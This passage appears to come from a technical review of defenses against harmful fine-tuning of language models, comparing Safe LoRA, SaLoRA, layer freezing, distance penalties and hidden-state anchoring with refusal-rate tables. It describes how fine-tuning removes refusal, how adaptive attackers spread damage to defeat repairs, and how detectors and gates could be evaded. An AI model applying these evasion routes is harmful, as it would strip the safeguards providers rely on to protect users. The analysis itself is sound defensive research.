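This operator leaves the component along $V$'s strongest direction unchanged and multiplies the component along $u_i$ by $\sigma_i^2/\sigma_1^2$. It isn't a true projector, but rescaling $V$ doesn't change it, which fixes one fault of Safe LoRA's fast operator. The two operators differ only by a constant factor, so a given threshold selects the same matrices with either one.

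They also ran both controls, a random subspace and scale-matched shrinkage to the length that full projection leaves. The table shows refusal rates on 50 harmful prompts as ranges over three training runs. The intact model refuses 92% to 96% of such prompts.

| Repair | Length of update left | Refusal, all seven matrices | Refusal, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Projection, threshold 0.5 | 28–79% | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00 |
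| Projection, threshold 0.7 | 17–31% | 0.52–0.80 | 0.06–0.12 |
| Projection of every matrix | 8–17% | 0.88–0.96 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Scale-matched shrinkage | 8–17% | 0.48–0.78 | 0.28–0.70 |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 0.02–0.36 | 0.02–0.22 |

Shrinkage alone restores much of the lost refusal, so reporting only the refusal rate after projection overstates how much the subspace contributes. Full projection still does better than shrinkage. For both attacks, the refusal rate in the worst projected run is 0.10 higher than in the best shrunken run, a difference of five prompts out of 50. Three runs per attack is a small sample, but the same result on two attacks is reasonable evidence that the direction of the repaired update matters as well as its size.

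It's less clear that the directions of $V$ matter. The scale-matched control preserves the exact direction that harmful training selected, and turning the update in almost any other direction would probably weaken its harmful effect. For example, suppose projection with a random subspace keeps 44% of an update's length. The projected update has a cosine similarity of 0.44 with the original. If the defender then shrinks it to 12% of the original length, its component along the original direction is only $0.12\times0.44\approx5\%$ of that length, whereas plain shrinkage to the same length leaves 12%. A random subspace could therefore beat plain shrinkage without containing any information about safety.

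The random-subspace control doesn't settle whether projection does more than shrink the update, because it left 42% to 46% of the update's length, while full projection left 8% to 17%. Its poor results are roughly what one would expect from a larger remaining update. A control that projects with a random subspace and then shrinks the result to the length left by full projection is missing.

The random control also gives a rough estimate of the subspace's dimension. Squaring 0.42 and 0.46 gives 18% and 21% of the update's squared size, which corresponds to around 800 dimensions in a matrix with 4,096 outputs. If the alignment subspace had the same dimension as the random ones, it was not small either.

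At lower thresholds, even the advantage over a random subspace disappears. Against the attention-only attack, projection at a threshold of 0.7 restored refusal to at most 0.12, while the random subspace restored it to up to 0.22 and left more of the update in place. This is probably because Safe LoRA's rule leaves every matrix above the threshold unchanged, and those matrices alone can do enough damage to keep refusal low. At Safe LoRA's default threshold of 0.5, projection restored almost no refusal after either attack. The CSULoRA experiments showed the same failure on Llama-3.2-3B at that threshold.

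Safe LoRA's own operator would probably shrink the selected updates much further. Under the assumptions used earlier to estimate its factors, it would leave about 4% of what this variant leaves.

### Removing an update's own strongest pieces

The repair that Lee and colleagues studied most closely removes the two strongest components of each matrix's update, without using $V$. After short attention-only attacks, it restored refusal to at least 0.76 on four models. On Tulu-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, refusal reached 1.00 in every run. Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair, and removing only one component there sometimes left refusal as low as 0.04.

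The repair also carried over to other prompts. Averaged over 12 runs on three models, it raised the refusal rate from 1% to 94% on AdvBench. On two other sets of harmful requests, it raised the rate from almost zero to 81% and 82%, compared with 88% and 94%, respectively, for the intact models. The repaired models refused 0.8% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 3.5% for the intact models, so the repair did not work by making the models refuse more in general.

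But ordinary changes to the training weakened it on Llama-3.1-8B. When the attack changed all seven matrices instead of only the attention matrices, repaired refusal fell from 99% of the intact rate to 74%, and longer training reduced it further. The table shows five all-matrix attacks in order of training length. The third column is calculated from the first two and is approximate because those columns are averages over many matrices.

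| Length of update | Squared size in top two pieces | Length left after removal | Refusal after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.202 (shortest run) | 50.4% | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 0.323 | 54.8% | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| 0.465 | 59.0% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| 0.614 | 60.1% | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 0.697 (longest run) | 60.5% | 0.44 | 0.34 |

The repair gets worse as training continues, even though the top two pieces hold a growing share of the update, because the whole update grows faster than that share does. The part left after removal triples in length. By the end it is about twice as large as the entire update from the shortest run, and that update was already enough to remove refusal. Nobody designed these longer runs to defeat the repair, and a customer who trained for longer on contaminated data would have the same effect.

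### Attackers who knew about the repair

Lee and colleagues then tested two attackers who knew that the defender would delete the top two pieces. The first spread the damage almost evenly over the 16 pieces available in each matrix, so the top two held 15% of the squared size instead of about 60%. The repair failed completely, with refusal at 0.00 in all three runs and the judge model rating 94% to 98% of the answers unsafe.

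The size of the leftover update doesn't explain this failure. Removing two pieces from the spread update leaves a length of about 0.21, close to the 0.22 left in the second run of the table above, where the repaired model refused 79% of the prompts. The deleted pieces contained most of what removed refusal in the ordinary run, whereas the leftover in the spread run is nearly the whole attack. Harmful training tends to concentrate its damage in a few pieces, but an attacker who knows that the defender relies on this tendency can avoid it. Deleting more pieces would help only slowly. If all 16 were equally strong, deleting four would still leave 87% of the update's length.

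The second attacker tried to build an update that didn't depend on its two strongest pieces, and was much less successful than the first. The attack removed refusal in only two of three runs, and in those two the repair restored it to between 72% and 94%. In a single run where the attacker tried to avoid depending on the four strongest pieces, the update stayed tiny and the model still refused 96% of the prompts. Knowing the defense was not enough to defeat it, so a defense that survives one adaptive attack may still fall to another.

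### Projection against the same two attackers

The projection based on $V$ held up against both attackers. The table uses the same repairs as before.

| Repair | Refusal, spread attack | Refusal, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Projection, threshold 0.5 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Projection, threshold 0.7 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Projection of every matrix | 0.94–0.98 | 0.92–0.94 |
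| Scale-matched shrinkage | 0.94–0.98 | 0.92–0.94 |
| Random subspace | 0.44–0.78 | 0.94–0.96 |

Shrinkage matched full projection exactly here, and Lee and colleagues correctly treat this as projection failing to beat a proper control. But both repairs had returned the model to its intact refusal rate, so neither could have beaten the other, and the comparison can't show whether the directions still mattered.

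The updates were also unusually easy to undo by shrinking them. Both attackers' updates had a length of about 0.23, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary attack on the same matrices. Full projection leaves 8% of the spread update, a length of about 0.02. It leaves the ordinary update with a length between 0.05 and 0.10, which was still large enough for direction to make a difference. The second attack was so fragile that projection with a random subspace restored refusal while leaving more than 40% of the update's length. Testing whether direction matters against these attackers would require comparing projection and shrinkage at a milder setting, where refusal is only partly restored.

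A more serious limit is that neither attacker was trying to defeat the projection. Both adapted to a different repair, the removal of the top two pieces, and their updates happened to be small, which helps any defense that works by shrinking. These results are therefore not evidence that Safe LoRA's projection survives an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew $V$ would have reason to favor the directions that the projection keeps, which can hold damage as well as safety because projection ignores sign. Lee and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

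### A warning that misses most failures

A defender might accept a repair that sometimes fails if there were a way to tell when it had failed. Lee and colleagues looked for a warning in the shape of the update. If the pieces of a matrix's update have strengths $s_1,s_2,\dots$, its participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^4}.$$

This ratio is 1 if a single piece holds the whole update and 16 if 16 pieces are equally strong. Strengths of 2 and 1 give $25/17\approx1.5$. The detector averages the ratio over the attention matrices and divides by the rank of the adapter, which gives a score of at most 1. A high score means the update is spread out, so deleting a few pieces is unlikely to help.

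They set the detector's alarm threshold at 0.546 using 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, three of which the detector flagged. They then applied it to 26 successful attacks. The top-two repair had failed on 14 of these, meaning it restored less than 80% of the original refusal rate. The detector flagged three.

All three came from the spread attacker, which scored about 0.97, far above the harmless maximum of 0.554. Lee and colleagues tried weaker versions of this attack, but none scored below 0.80, so no version they tried both avoided detection and defeated the repair. The 11 missed failures, ten from ordinary attacks and one from the second attacker, scored between 0.30 and 0.37, well inside the harmless range.

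The detector is therefore better at catching deliberate attackers than careless customers. The results for longer training help explain why. Across the last three runs, the share of squared size in the top two pieces barely changed, while refusal after repair fell by half. A detector that measures only the shape of an update can't detect that the update has grown. The length left after removal might be a better warning, though long harmless training would presumably make that large too. The harmless fine-tunes also came from a single instruction dataset, and other kinds of customer data might produce more spread-out updates and more false alarms.

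### How much of the task survives

Full projection leaves 8% to 17% of the update's length, but the experiment doesn't measure how well the model would still perform a customer's task. Lee and colleagues projected adapters trained on purely harmful data, so there was no task to preserve, as in Safe LoRA's headline test.

They did measure how much deleting an update's strongest pieces hurt task performance, using nine adapters whose training data was 5% to 35% harmful. When they deleted the fewest pieces that restored refusal, the repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in predicting held-out reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in word overlap between those references and the models' own answers. The models evidently still assigned high probability to the right kind of answer but often wrote something else. The 28% is rough, because the overlap score uses only 50 answers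 and a percentage of a gain is unstable when the gain is small. Even so, a provider who checked only the prediction score would have concluded that the repair barely hurt task performance.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) give better evidence in *SafeCOMM* of how Safe LoRA affects task accuracy. They fine-tuned three models on telecommunications questions with no harmful examples, and then repaired the models' safety. The table shows results for the largest of their three datasets. Accuracy is on telecom questions, and a judge model classified answers to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe. The last column shows a much simpler defense, which adds 2,500 harmful requests with refusals to the training data.

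| Model | Accuracy: original → fine-tuned → Safe LoRA | Unsafe: original → fine-tuned → Safe LoRA | Added refusals: accuracy, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 29.0% → 38.7% → 37.3% | 5.0% → 36.7% → 10.2% | 38.7%, 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% → 47.6% → 46.7% | 11.3% → 27.0% → 12.7% | 47.6%, 10.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 34.7% → 48.8% → 46.5% | 18.2% → 34.5% → 21.8% | 48.7%, 15.7% |

In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, Safe LoRA removed 78% to 91% of the added harmfulness and kept 84% to 94% of the accuracy gained. This is the selective repair that its designers promised, and the testers had no obvious reason to favor the method, since they also developed a competitor, SafeMERGE. But they chose the threshold that best balanced safety and accuracy, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic for a provider who has to choose it in advance.

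The result doesn't show that the selectivity comes from $V$. Removing the last part of an update may reduce harmfulness much more than accuracy, whatever direction that part has, and no scale-matched control tested this. Adding refusals to the training data gave fewer unsafe answers than Safe LoRA for every model, dataset and set of harmful prompts in the supervised experiments, and higher accuracy in eight of nine cases. Safe LoRA's remaining advantage is that a provider can apply it to a finished adapter without any safety data.

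Djuhera and colleagues found that thresholds around 0.6 worked best against accidental damage, and these changed only a small portion of the adapter's layers. But in the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B by Lee and colleagues, a threshold of 0.5 restored almost no refusal, and even 0.7 left the attention-only attack nearly intact. Safe LoRA's stronger shrinkage might narrow this gap, but both operators leave matrices above the threshold unchanged. A threshold set to suit honest customers will therefore probably give little protection against someone who uploads mostly harmful data.

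### Safe LoRA after harmful reinforcement learning

Most attacks in this literature train the model to imitate harmful answers. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning to make Llama-3-8B comply with harmful requests, then tried to repair the model with Safe LoRA at a threshold of 0.5. A judge graded harmfulness from 1 to 5, and accuracy is an average over two classification tasks and grade-school mathematics.

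| Attack | Harmfulness: intact → attacked → Safe LoRA | Accuracy: intact → attacked → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating harmful answers | 1.15 → 4.81 → 3.12 | 78.3% → 66.1% → 72.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.15 → 4.96 → 3.33 | 78.3% → 80.9% → 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that existing defenses are substantially weaker against reinforcement learning. But the difference is small for Safe LoRA, a reduction of 1.63 points compared with 1.69. More importantly, both repaired models remained quite harmful, with mean grades above 3.

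The accuracy scores suggest that Safe LoRA acted much like plain shrinkage. After the imitation attack, it moved harmfulness 46% of the way back to the intact model's grade and accuracy 52% of the way back. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 43% and 50%. The repair raised accuracy after one attack and lowered it after the other, moving it towards the intact model's score both times. Plain shrinkage would do much the same, since it weakens all the changes the update made, both helpful and harmful. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither score needs to respond in proportion to the update's size. Still, the pattern looks very different from the telecom results, where most of the harm disappeared and most of the task performance remained.

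### SaLoRA with harmful data

The SaLoRA paper tested the method only after training on harmless data. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues also tested it after training on data that included harmful examples. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples, either all harmless or with 5% harmful pairs, and used keyword matching to count how many of 100 harmful requests the models refused.

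| Model | Training data | Attack success: LoRA | Attack success: SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmless | 5% | 1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmless | 1% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% harmful | 96% | 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5% harmful | 94% | 88% |

Ordinary LoRA preserved safety during harmless training, leaving no damage for SaLoRA to prevent. Qwen complied with 0% of the harmful requests before training with ordinary LoRA and 1% after it, and Llama's compliance fell from 18% to 5%. The survey's report that SaLoRA preserved safety almost perfectly during harmless training is therefore weak evidence that it works.

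Harmful data did a great deal of damage, and SaLoRA prevented little of it. The 12-point improvement on Llama is probably real, but the 6-point improvement on Qwen is about one and a half times its standard error and could be noise. SaLoRA also did badly in the GuardSpace paper's reproduction, so a single faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the result, although other settings might have worked better on models this small. The test was hard for other methods too. In a separate experiment on the same Llama model, with a different scorer, Lisa, a defense that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, lowered the share of harmful outputs only from 89.0% to 78.5%.

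Contamination of 5% was also more severe than it sounds, because 5% of a 5,000-example dataset is 250 harmful examples. Lee and colleagues needed only 100 to bring refusal close to zero on all six models they attacked. In Lee and colleagues' mixed datasets of 100 examples, 5% was only five. To judge how much contamination a defense can tolerate, a provider therefore needs to know both the number of harmful examples and their share of the data.

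This test used ordinary harmful pairs, not ones chosen to get around SaLoRA. SaLoRA's projector kept every update from writing directly to the 32 output directions it protects in each adapted matrix, but training still removed most of the refusal. On these two models, either SaLoRA protected the wrong directions or an update can remove refusal without writing to the right ones.

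## Whether harmful updates have other routes

If SaLoRA protected the right directions and harmful training still removed refusal, then harmful updates have other routes. Researchers have tested for such routes more directly by finding a part of the model that refusal depends on, preventing training from changing it, and repeating the attack. If refusal still disappears, other routes exist, provided that the protected part was the right one.

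### Freezing individual weights

In 2024, Wei and colleagues ran an early version of this test on Llama-2-7B-chat. They ranked individual weights by their importance for refusal, froze the highest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success, scored by phrase matching.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
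| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 19% | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 48% | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 67% | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Freezing weights helped when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples but made almost no difference with 100, even when two thirds of the weights were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

A simpler explanation is that the freeze may have left many of the most useful weights for an attack free to change. The ranking estimates how much refusal would suffer if a weight were set to zero, so the score is proportional to the weight's current size. Suppose one weight is 0.1 with a gradient of 0.1, and another is 0.001 with a gradient of 5. The first scores 0.01 and the second 0.005, so the defender freezes the first one sooner, even though a step of plain gradient descent would move the second 50 times as far.

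Wei and colleagues also did not freeze a random selection of weights for comparison, and phrase matching tends to exaggerate the damage from Alpaca training. They froze individual weights rather than directions because they saw no easy way to freeze directions. Kim and colleagues later protected refusal much better by freezing 10% of the coefficients in a rotated basis than by freezing 10% of the original weights, so the failure of freezing individual weights is only weak evidence that freezing a subspace would fail too.

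### Freezing the layers where refusal can be restored

Lee and colleagues had better evidence for what to protect. They repeated their full transplant at a series of layers, each time replacing all the damaged model's activations at that layer with the original model's. After an attack on Llama-3.1-8B with 100 harmful examples, refusal reached at most 0.05 with a transplant at layer 12, but between 0.77 and 0.91 with one at layer 15. (The model's 32 layers are numbered 0 to 31.) Transplanting activations from a harmless prompt restored refusal to at most 0.10, so the recovery wasn't just a side effect of disturbing the model.

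The *recovery depth* is the shallowest tested layer at which a transplant restores at least half as much refusal as a transplant at the last layer. It was layer 15 in all three of these runs. The attack had also changed layers 16 to 31, but those layers still produced refusals when they received the original activations. This suggests that the decisive damage was in layers 0 to 15 and that freezing them would protect refusal.

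Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the attack. They did the same on five other models, choosing the boundary from each model's recovery depth. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of each model. The table gives ranges over three training runs. Llama-Guard-3 classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal: intact | Refusal: attack with freeze | Unsafe: no freeze | Unsafe: freeze | Unsafe: control |
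|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.00 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
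| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

The freeze preserved almost no explicit refusals on any model, but the judge rated more answers safe than this would suggest, especially for OLMo-2-13B. Across the six models, the share of answers that were safe despite containing no refusal phrase rose from 7% without the freeze to 30% with it. Most of these answers mention that the request is illegal or unethical. The control produced little of this improvement on most models, so the frozen layers matter for safety, but protecting them is far from enough.

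The result doesn't depend on LoRA. Full fine-tuning with the same layers frozen also reduced Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate to 0.01 or less. Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT, a 2025 defense that freezes a band of middle layers, on the four models for which its developers had published a band. After harmful training, refusal rates were between 0.00 and 0.19, about the same as when they froze an equally wide band elsewhere. SPPFT's developers had tested it on backdoors and ordinary instruction data, which are easier to defend against than direct harmful training.

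### The damage moves to later layers

When Lee and colleagues transplanted activations into the Llama model attacked with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the recovery depth had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. It had to move to at least layer 18, because the frozen layers are identical in both models and a transplant at layer 17 or below changes nothing. But transplants at layers 18, 21 and 24 still restored almost no refusal, so the recovery depth moved further than the freezing required.

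In the unrestricted attack, the changes to the upper layers weren't enough to remove refusal once the model's original activations were restored at layer 15. When the lower layers were frozen during training, changes to the upper layers alone removed refusal, which is direct evidence of a second route. The total update was smaller than in the unrestricted attack, but the trainable matrices each changed more on average.

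The recovery depth moved this far only when the freeze covered the original site. With layers 0 to 5 frozen, it stayed at 15. With layers 0 to 11 frozen, it was 15 in one run and 18 in the other two. Freezing layers 0 to 23 moved it to about 29 or 30. Lee and colleagues tested one boundary on each of the other five models, and the recovery depth was two to nine layers above the frozen region.

A test in the other direction supported the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues took layer 28 activations from the Llama model attacked under the freeze and put them into the intact model. The intact model's refusal rate fell from at least 0.93 to zero. With activations from a harmlessly fine-tuned model, its refusal rate was still at least 0.78.

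These experiments refute exclusivity for a block of layers, but a subspace defense can protect a few directions in every layer. The second route might use the same refusal directions as the first, but later in the model. Lee and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction from the activations at only the last layer eliminates refusal in intact models, so an attacker who can change only the upper layers can target that direction there. An output-side projection that covered all layers might block both routes.

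One measurement suggests that such a projection would remove very little of a harmful update. The updates were only 2.1 to 2.5 times as strong along the refusal direction as along a random one. If these ratios compare lengths, a matrix with 4,096 outputs would have at most about 0.15% of its update's squared size along the refusal direction, though a component this small could still be important.

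### When freezing works

Freezing layers can protect a model well when there is very little harmful data. After training on five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with layers 0 to 17 frozen and at most 5% without the freeze. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all its refusals after 25 examples, and Tulu and Qwen kept some. Yi did about equally well with either end of the model frozen.

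This fits the earlier result with mixed datasets of 100 examples, where freezing the lower layers kept refusal at 0.74 to 0.92 with 5% harmful data but failed with 15%. At 5%, freezing the same number of upper layers left refusal at 0.06 or less. Freezing the lower layers also preserved about 88% of the improvement in predicting reference answers for the ordinary task, based on the midpoints of the reported ranges. This measure may overstate how well the model would write its own answers, as with the repair that removes an update's strongest pieces.

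Harmful updates therefore have a second route, but using it takes more harmful data, so freezing is useful mainly against accidental contamination. A hostile customer might not need more examples, because repeating the same few could also work. The model saw each harmful example only three times in these runs, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether freezing would still work after more passes through the same five examples.

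Lee and colleagues also tried leaving only the last layer trainable. Training on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal to 0.11 or less on four of the six models. Refusal was higher on the OLMo models, at 0.66 to 0.73 on the 7B version and 0.90 to 0.96 on the 13B version. Qwen2.5-14B stopped refusing explicitly but gave unsafe answers to at most 3% of the requests, so the attack did little harm there. Freezing everything but one layer also severely restricts honest customers, and they didn't measure how well a model can learn a task under that restriction.

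When the first four layers were left free instead, all six models gave unsafe answers to at least half of the harmful requests. A defense that protects only a band of middle layers therefore still allows harmful updates to the early layers.

### Small updates can still remove refusal

If harmful updates have to be large, a provider could limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights instead of looking for a safety subspace. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Safety Anchor*. They trained the model on 500 harmful examples while penalizing its distance from the aligned weights, then measured the harmful score, which is the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a judge model classifies as harmful.

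Between steps 60 and 600, the distance barely changed (0.90 to 0.88), but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. Ordinary training on a sentiment task without the penalty moved the weights by more than 2. A harmful update can therefore be less than half as large as a harmless one.

This is compatible with the finding that shrinking a finished update restores refusal. Shrinking moves the weights straight back towards the aligned model, whereas a distance penalty during training still lets the update change direction. Two updates of length 0.9 can be as much as 1.8 apart, so the optimizer can find a more harmful update of the same size.

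The constraint was a mild penalty, although Lu and colleagues describe it as strict. With a coefficient of 0.01 and a distance of 0.9, it added less than 0.01 to the training loss. The experiment shows that a distance of about 0.9 is enough to remove refusal, but not whether a tighter limit would preserve it. A similar penalty on how far the activations moved gave the same pattern. Total movement stayed almost constant from step 120 to step 480, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59.

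### Training in random directions

To find out whether harmful directions are rare, Lu and colleagues restricted the update of each matrix to rank one:

$$\Delta W=b\,a^\top,\qquad \Delta W\,x=(a\cdot x)\,b.$$

Lu and colleagues drew the input vector $a$ at random and froze it, so training could change only the output vector $b$. In eight trials with different random vectors, the harmful score always exceeded 65. The eight updates were almost orthogonal, with cosine similarities below 0.01. The researchers conclude that harmful directions are everywhere, and that a defense can't work by blocking a few of them.

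The restriction is looser than "rank one" suggests. Only one of the two vectors in each update was random, and the optimizer chose the other, the output vector. If the experiment adapted all seven large matrices in each layer, as in the paper's standard setup, the output vectors contained almost 1.4 million trainable numbers in total.

The trials are good evidence that harmful updates are not restricted to one small subspace on the input side. A random vector with 4,096 entries has on average 0.8% of its squared length in any given 32-dimensional subspace. If harmful updates had to respond to inputs in one such subspace, the eight random vectors would probably not all have worked.

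But the evidence isn't conclusive, because activations can be much larger in some directions than in others. Suppose the protected input direction is $(1,0)$, an activation is $x=(10,1)$, and the random vector is $a=(0.1,0.995)$. Only 1% of $a$'s squared length lies in the protected direction, but that direction contributes 1 to $a\cdot x$ and the other contributes 0.995, so about half of the update's response comes from the protected direction. For the same reason, the trials don't refute GuardSpace, which blocks responses to a whole set of stored harmful activations. A cleaner test would remove $a$'s component in the protected subspace before training.

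The trials provide no comparable evidence about the output side, because the output vectors were free to settle on the same direction every time. The low similarity between the updates doesn't rule this out. For two updates,

$$\langle\Delta W_i,\Delta W_j\rangle=(b_i\cdot b_j)(a_i\cdot a_j).$$

The random input vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the product is close to zero relative to the updates' sizes even if $b_i$ and $b_j$ are identical. If these vectors were identical across all eight attacks, a defender could stop every attack by blocking a single output direction in each matrix, even though the updates are almost orthogonal.

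Research on ordinary fine-tuning makes this possibility more plausible. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) found in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* that LoRA works nearly as well when its input matrix $A$ is random and frozen, but noticeably worse when the output matrix $B$ is frozen instead. An adapter with $A$ fixed uses only part of the input but can still produce any output, whereas one with $B$ fixed can produce outputs only in a small random subspace. Success with random input vectors is therefore normal for many tasks, not just harmful ones.

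Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on the same task from five random starting points. The learned $B$ matrices were similar across the five runs, but the $A$ matrices were not. The $B$ matrices differed when the tasks differed. If harmful fine-tuning behaves the same way, the output vectors in the eight trials may have had much in common.

This could happen if harmful prompts produce similar activations $x$ at some layer. Then $a\cdot x$ is roughly the same for all of them, and the update adds nearly the same multiple of $b$ to each. Training can rescale $b$ to compensate for whatever value the random $a$ gives. If the update needs to cancel a refusal direction, almost any input vector $a$ will work, but $b$ has to point opposite to that direction.

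Lu and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't distinguish between the two sides. If $G$ is the gradient of the harmful loss for the whole matrix, the gradient for $b$ is $Ga$. For a random $a$, $Ga$ is nonzero with probability one, so some small change to $b$ will reduce the loss. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee that training will restore harmful behavior. The same proof would apply to a loss on mathematics problems.

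An easy first test for an exclusive output-side subspace would be to compare the eight output vectors for each matrix. A stronger test would freeze $b$ at a random value and train $a$, or remove an estimated refusal subspace from $b$ throughout training. Lu and colleagues report none of these tests.

Even if the output vectors did share a direction, blocking it in every update might not be enough. Updates could still cause harm indirectly, through the original weights of later matrices, which may be why Nadaf's gradient projection failed.

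### Anchoring the last hidden state

Lu and colleagues propose protecting the last hidden state $h$ (the activation after the final layer), which all the routes pass through. A language model uses $h$ to compute a score $h\cdot w_t$ for each possible next token $t$. If the token vectors $w_t$ stay fixed, an update can change the next-token probabilities for a prompt only by changing $h$. Exclusivity therefore holds by construction, but only for one prompt and one token at a time.

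Their defense, Safety Bottleneck Regularization, has two steps.

1. Before training, run the aligned model on $K$ harmful prompts and store the last hidden state $h_0(x_i)$ at the end of each prompt.
2. During training, add a penalty to the task loss for moving away from these stored states, called anchors:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\|h(x_i)-h_0(x_i)\|^2.$$

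In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for 20 epochs on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples in the data, $K = 8$ and $\lambda = 50$. The average harmful score was 70.70 with plain fine-tuning and 5.68 with anchoring, while average task performance was almost identical (78.07 and 78.17). The best competing defense, which keeps the probabilities of the first few answer tokens close to the original model's, had a harmful score of 25.10. Even a single anchor reduced the score on the sentiment task from 67.8 to about 6.

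Anchoring an earlier layer didn't work. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2 and 55.9 at layer 30, but only 5.8 at the final layer. This fits the layer-freezing results, since in both cases training could still change the layers above the protected ones.

It's harder to explain why a few anchors protect against other harmful requests. Lu and colleagues found that the intact model's last hidden states were closer to an anchor for unseen harmful prompts than for harmless ones. The average squared distance was about 2.5 for the harmful prompts and about 6.8 for the harmless ones. But the harmless prompts came from a sentiment classification dataset, so they differed from the harmful ones in format as well as harmfulness. The hidden states for harmless questions about dangerous subjects might be much closer to the anchor. Lu and colleagues did not test whether the defended model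 refuses such questions.

The experiments also lack an important baseline, which is to add refusals of the same eight prompts to the training data. This might work about as well as anchoring, since *Safety at One Shot* repaired damaged models by training on a single refusal. Without that comparison, the experiments can't show how much of the benefit comes from constraining the hidden state.

The defense also held up under harder conditions. It held for 50 epochs of training, and the harmful score was 7.3 with 30% harmful data. In a backdoor attack, which trains the model to give harmful answers only when a trigger appears in the prompt, the score on prompts with the trigger was 4.7, compared with 65.7 for plain fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues did not test the defense against an attacker who knew about the anchors. Such an attacker would look for gaps in the penalty, which constrains only the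 first token of the answer, and only for prompts whose hidden states lie near an anchor.

The provider also has to run the training. In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to remove that requirement by building a gate into an open-weight model after its final layer. During fine-tuning, the gate blocks gradients from examples whose hidden states resemble stored harmful ones, so the earlier layers learn nothing from those examples, whichever route the update would have taken.

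In its exact form, the gate turns a hidden state $h$, written as a row, into $(hWh^\top)h$. The defender chooses a fixed matrix $W$ so that $hW=0$ for the stored harmful states. This makes the gradient zero, but it also makes the output zero, so no later adapter could recover the original state. In practice, Huang and colleagues use a threshold to decide which gradients to block. They report that attack success after harmful fine-tuning stayed close to its original level in six combinations of model and dataset.

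However, they exclude attackers who delete, bypass or replace the gate, arguing that this would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is true only if the provider can make the gate hard to remove, for example through encryption. The gate and its adapter are designed to leave the model's answers unchanged, so anyone who could delete both would have an ordinary model they could fine-tune without restriction.

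## Whether orthogonality lasts as training continues

A projection defense can fail even when nobody is trying to evade it. Defenders usually estimate the safety subspace from the aligned model, but every training step changes the model, and the directions that matter for safety may change too. Updates that remain orthogonal to the original subspace could then start to weaken safety partway through a long run.

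### What the first-order argument leaves out

Let $\mathcal L_s$ be a safety loss, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests. Let $g_s$ be its gradient at the current weights $\theta$, and $H_s$ its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. For a small step $\Delta$,

$$\mathcal L_s(\theta+\Delta)\approx\mathcal L_s(\theta)+g_s\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_s\,\Delta.$$

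If the step is orthogonal to the safety gradient $g_s$, the first-order change in the safety loss is zero. Halving the step cuts the curvature term to a quarter, so a small enough step leaves the safety loss almost unchanged. SafeGrad and SPF rely on this argument.

The argument covers a single small step, but a training run can take thousands, and the curvature terms can add up. The safety gradient also changes as the weights move, so a direction orthogonal to it at the start may not be orthogonal later.

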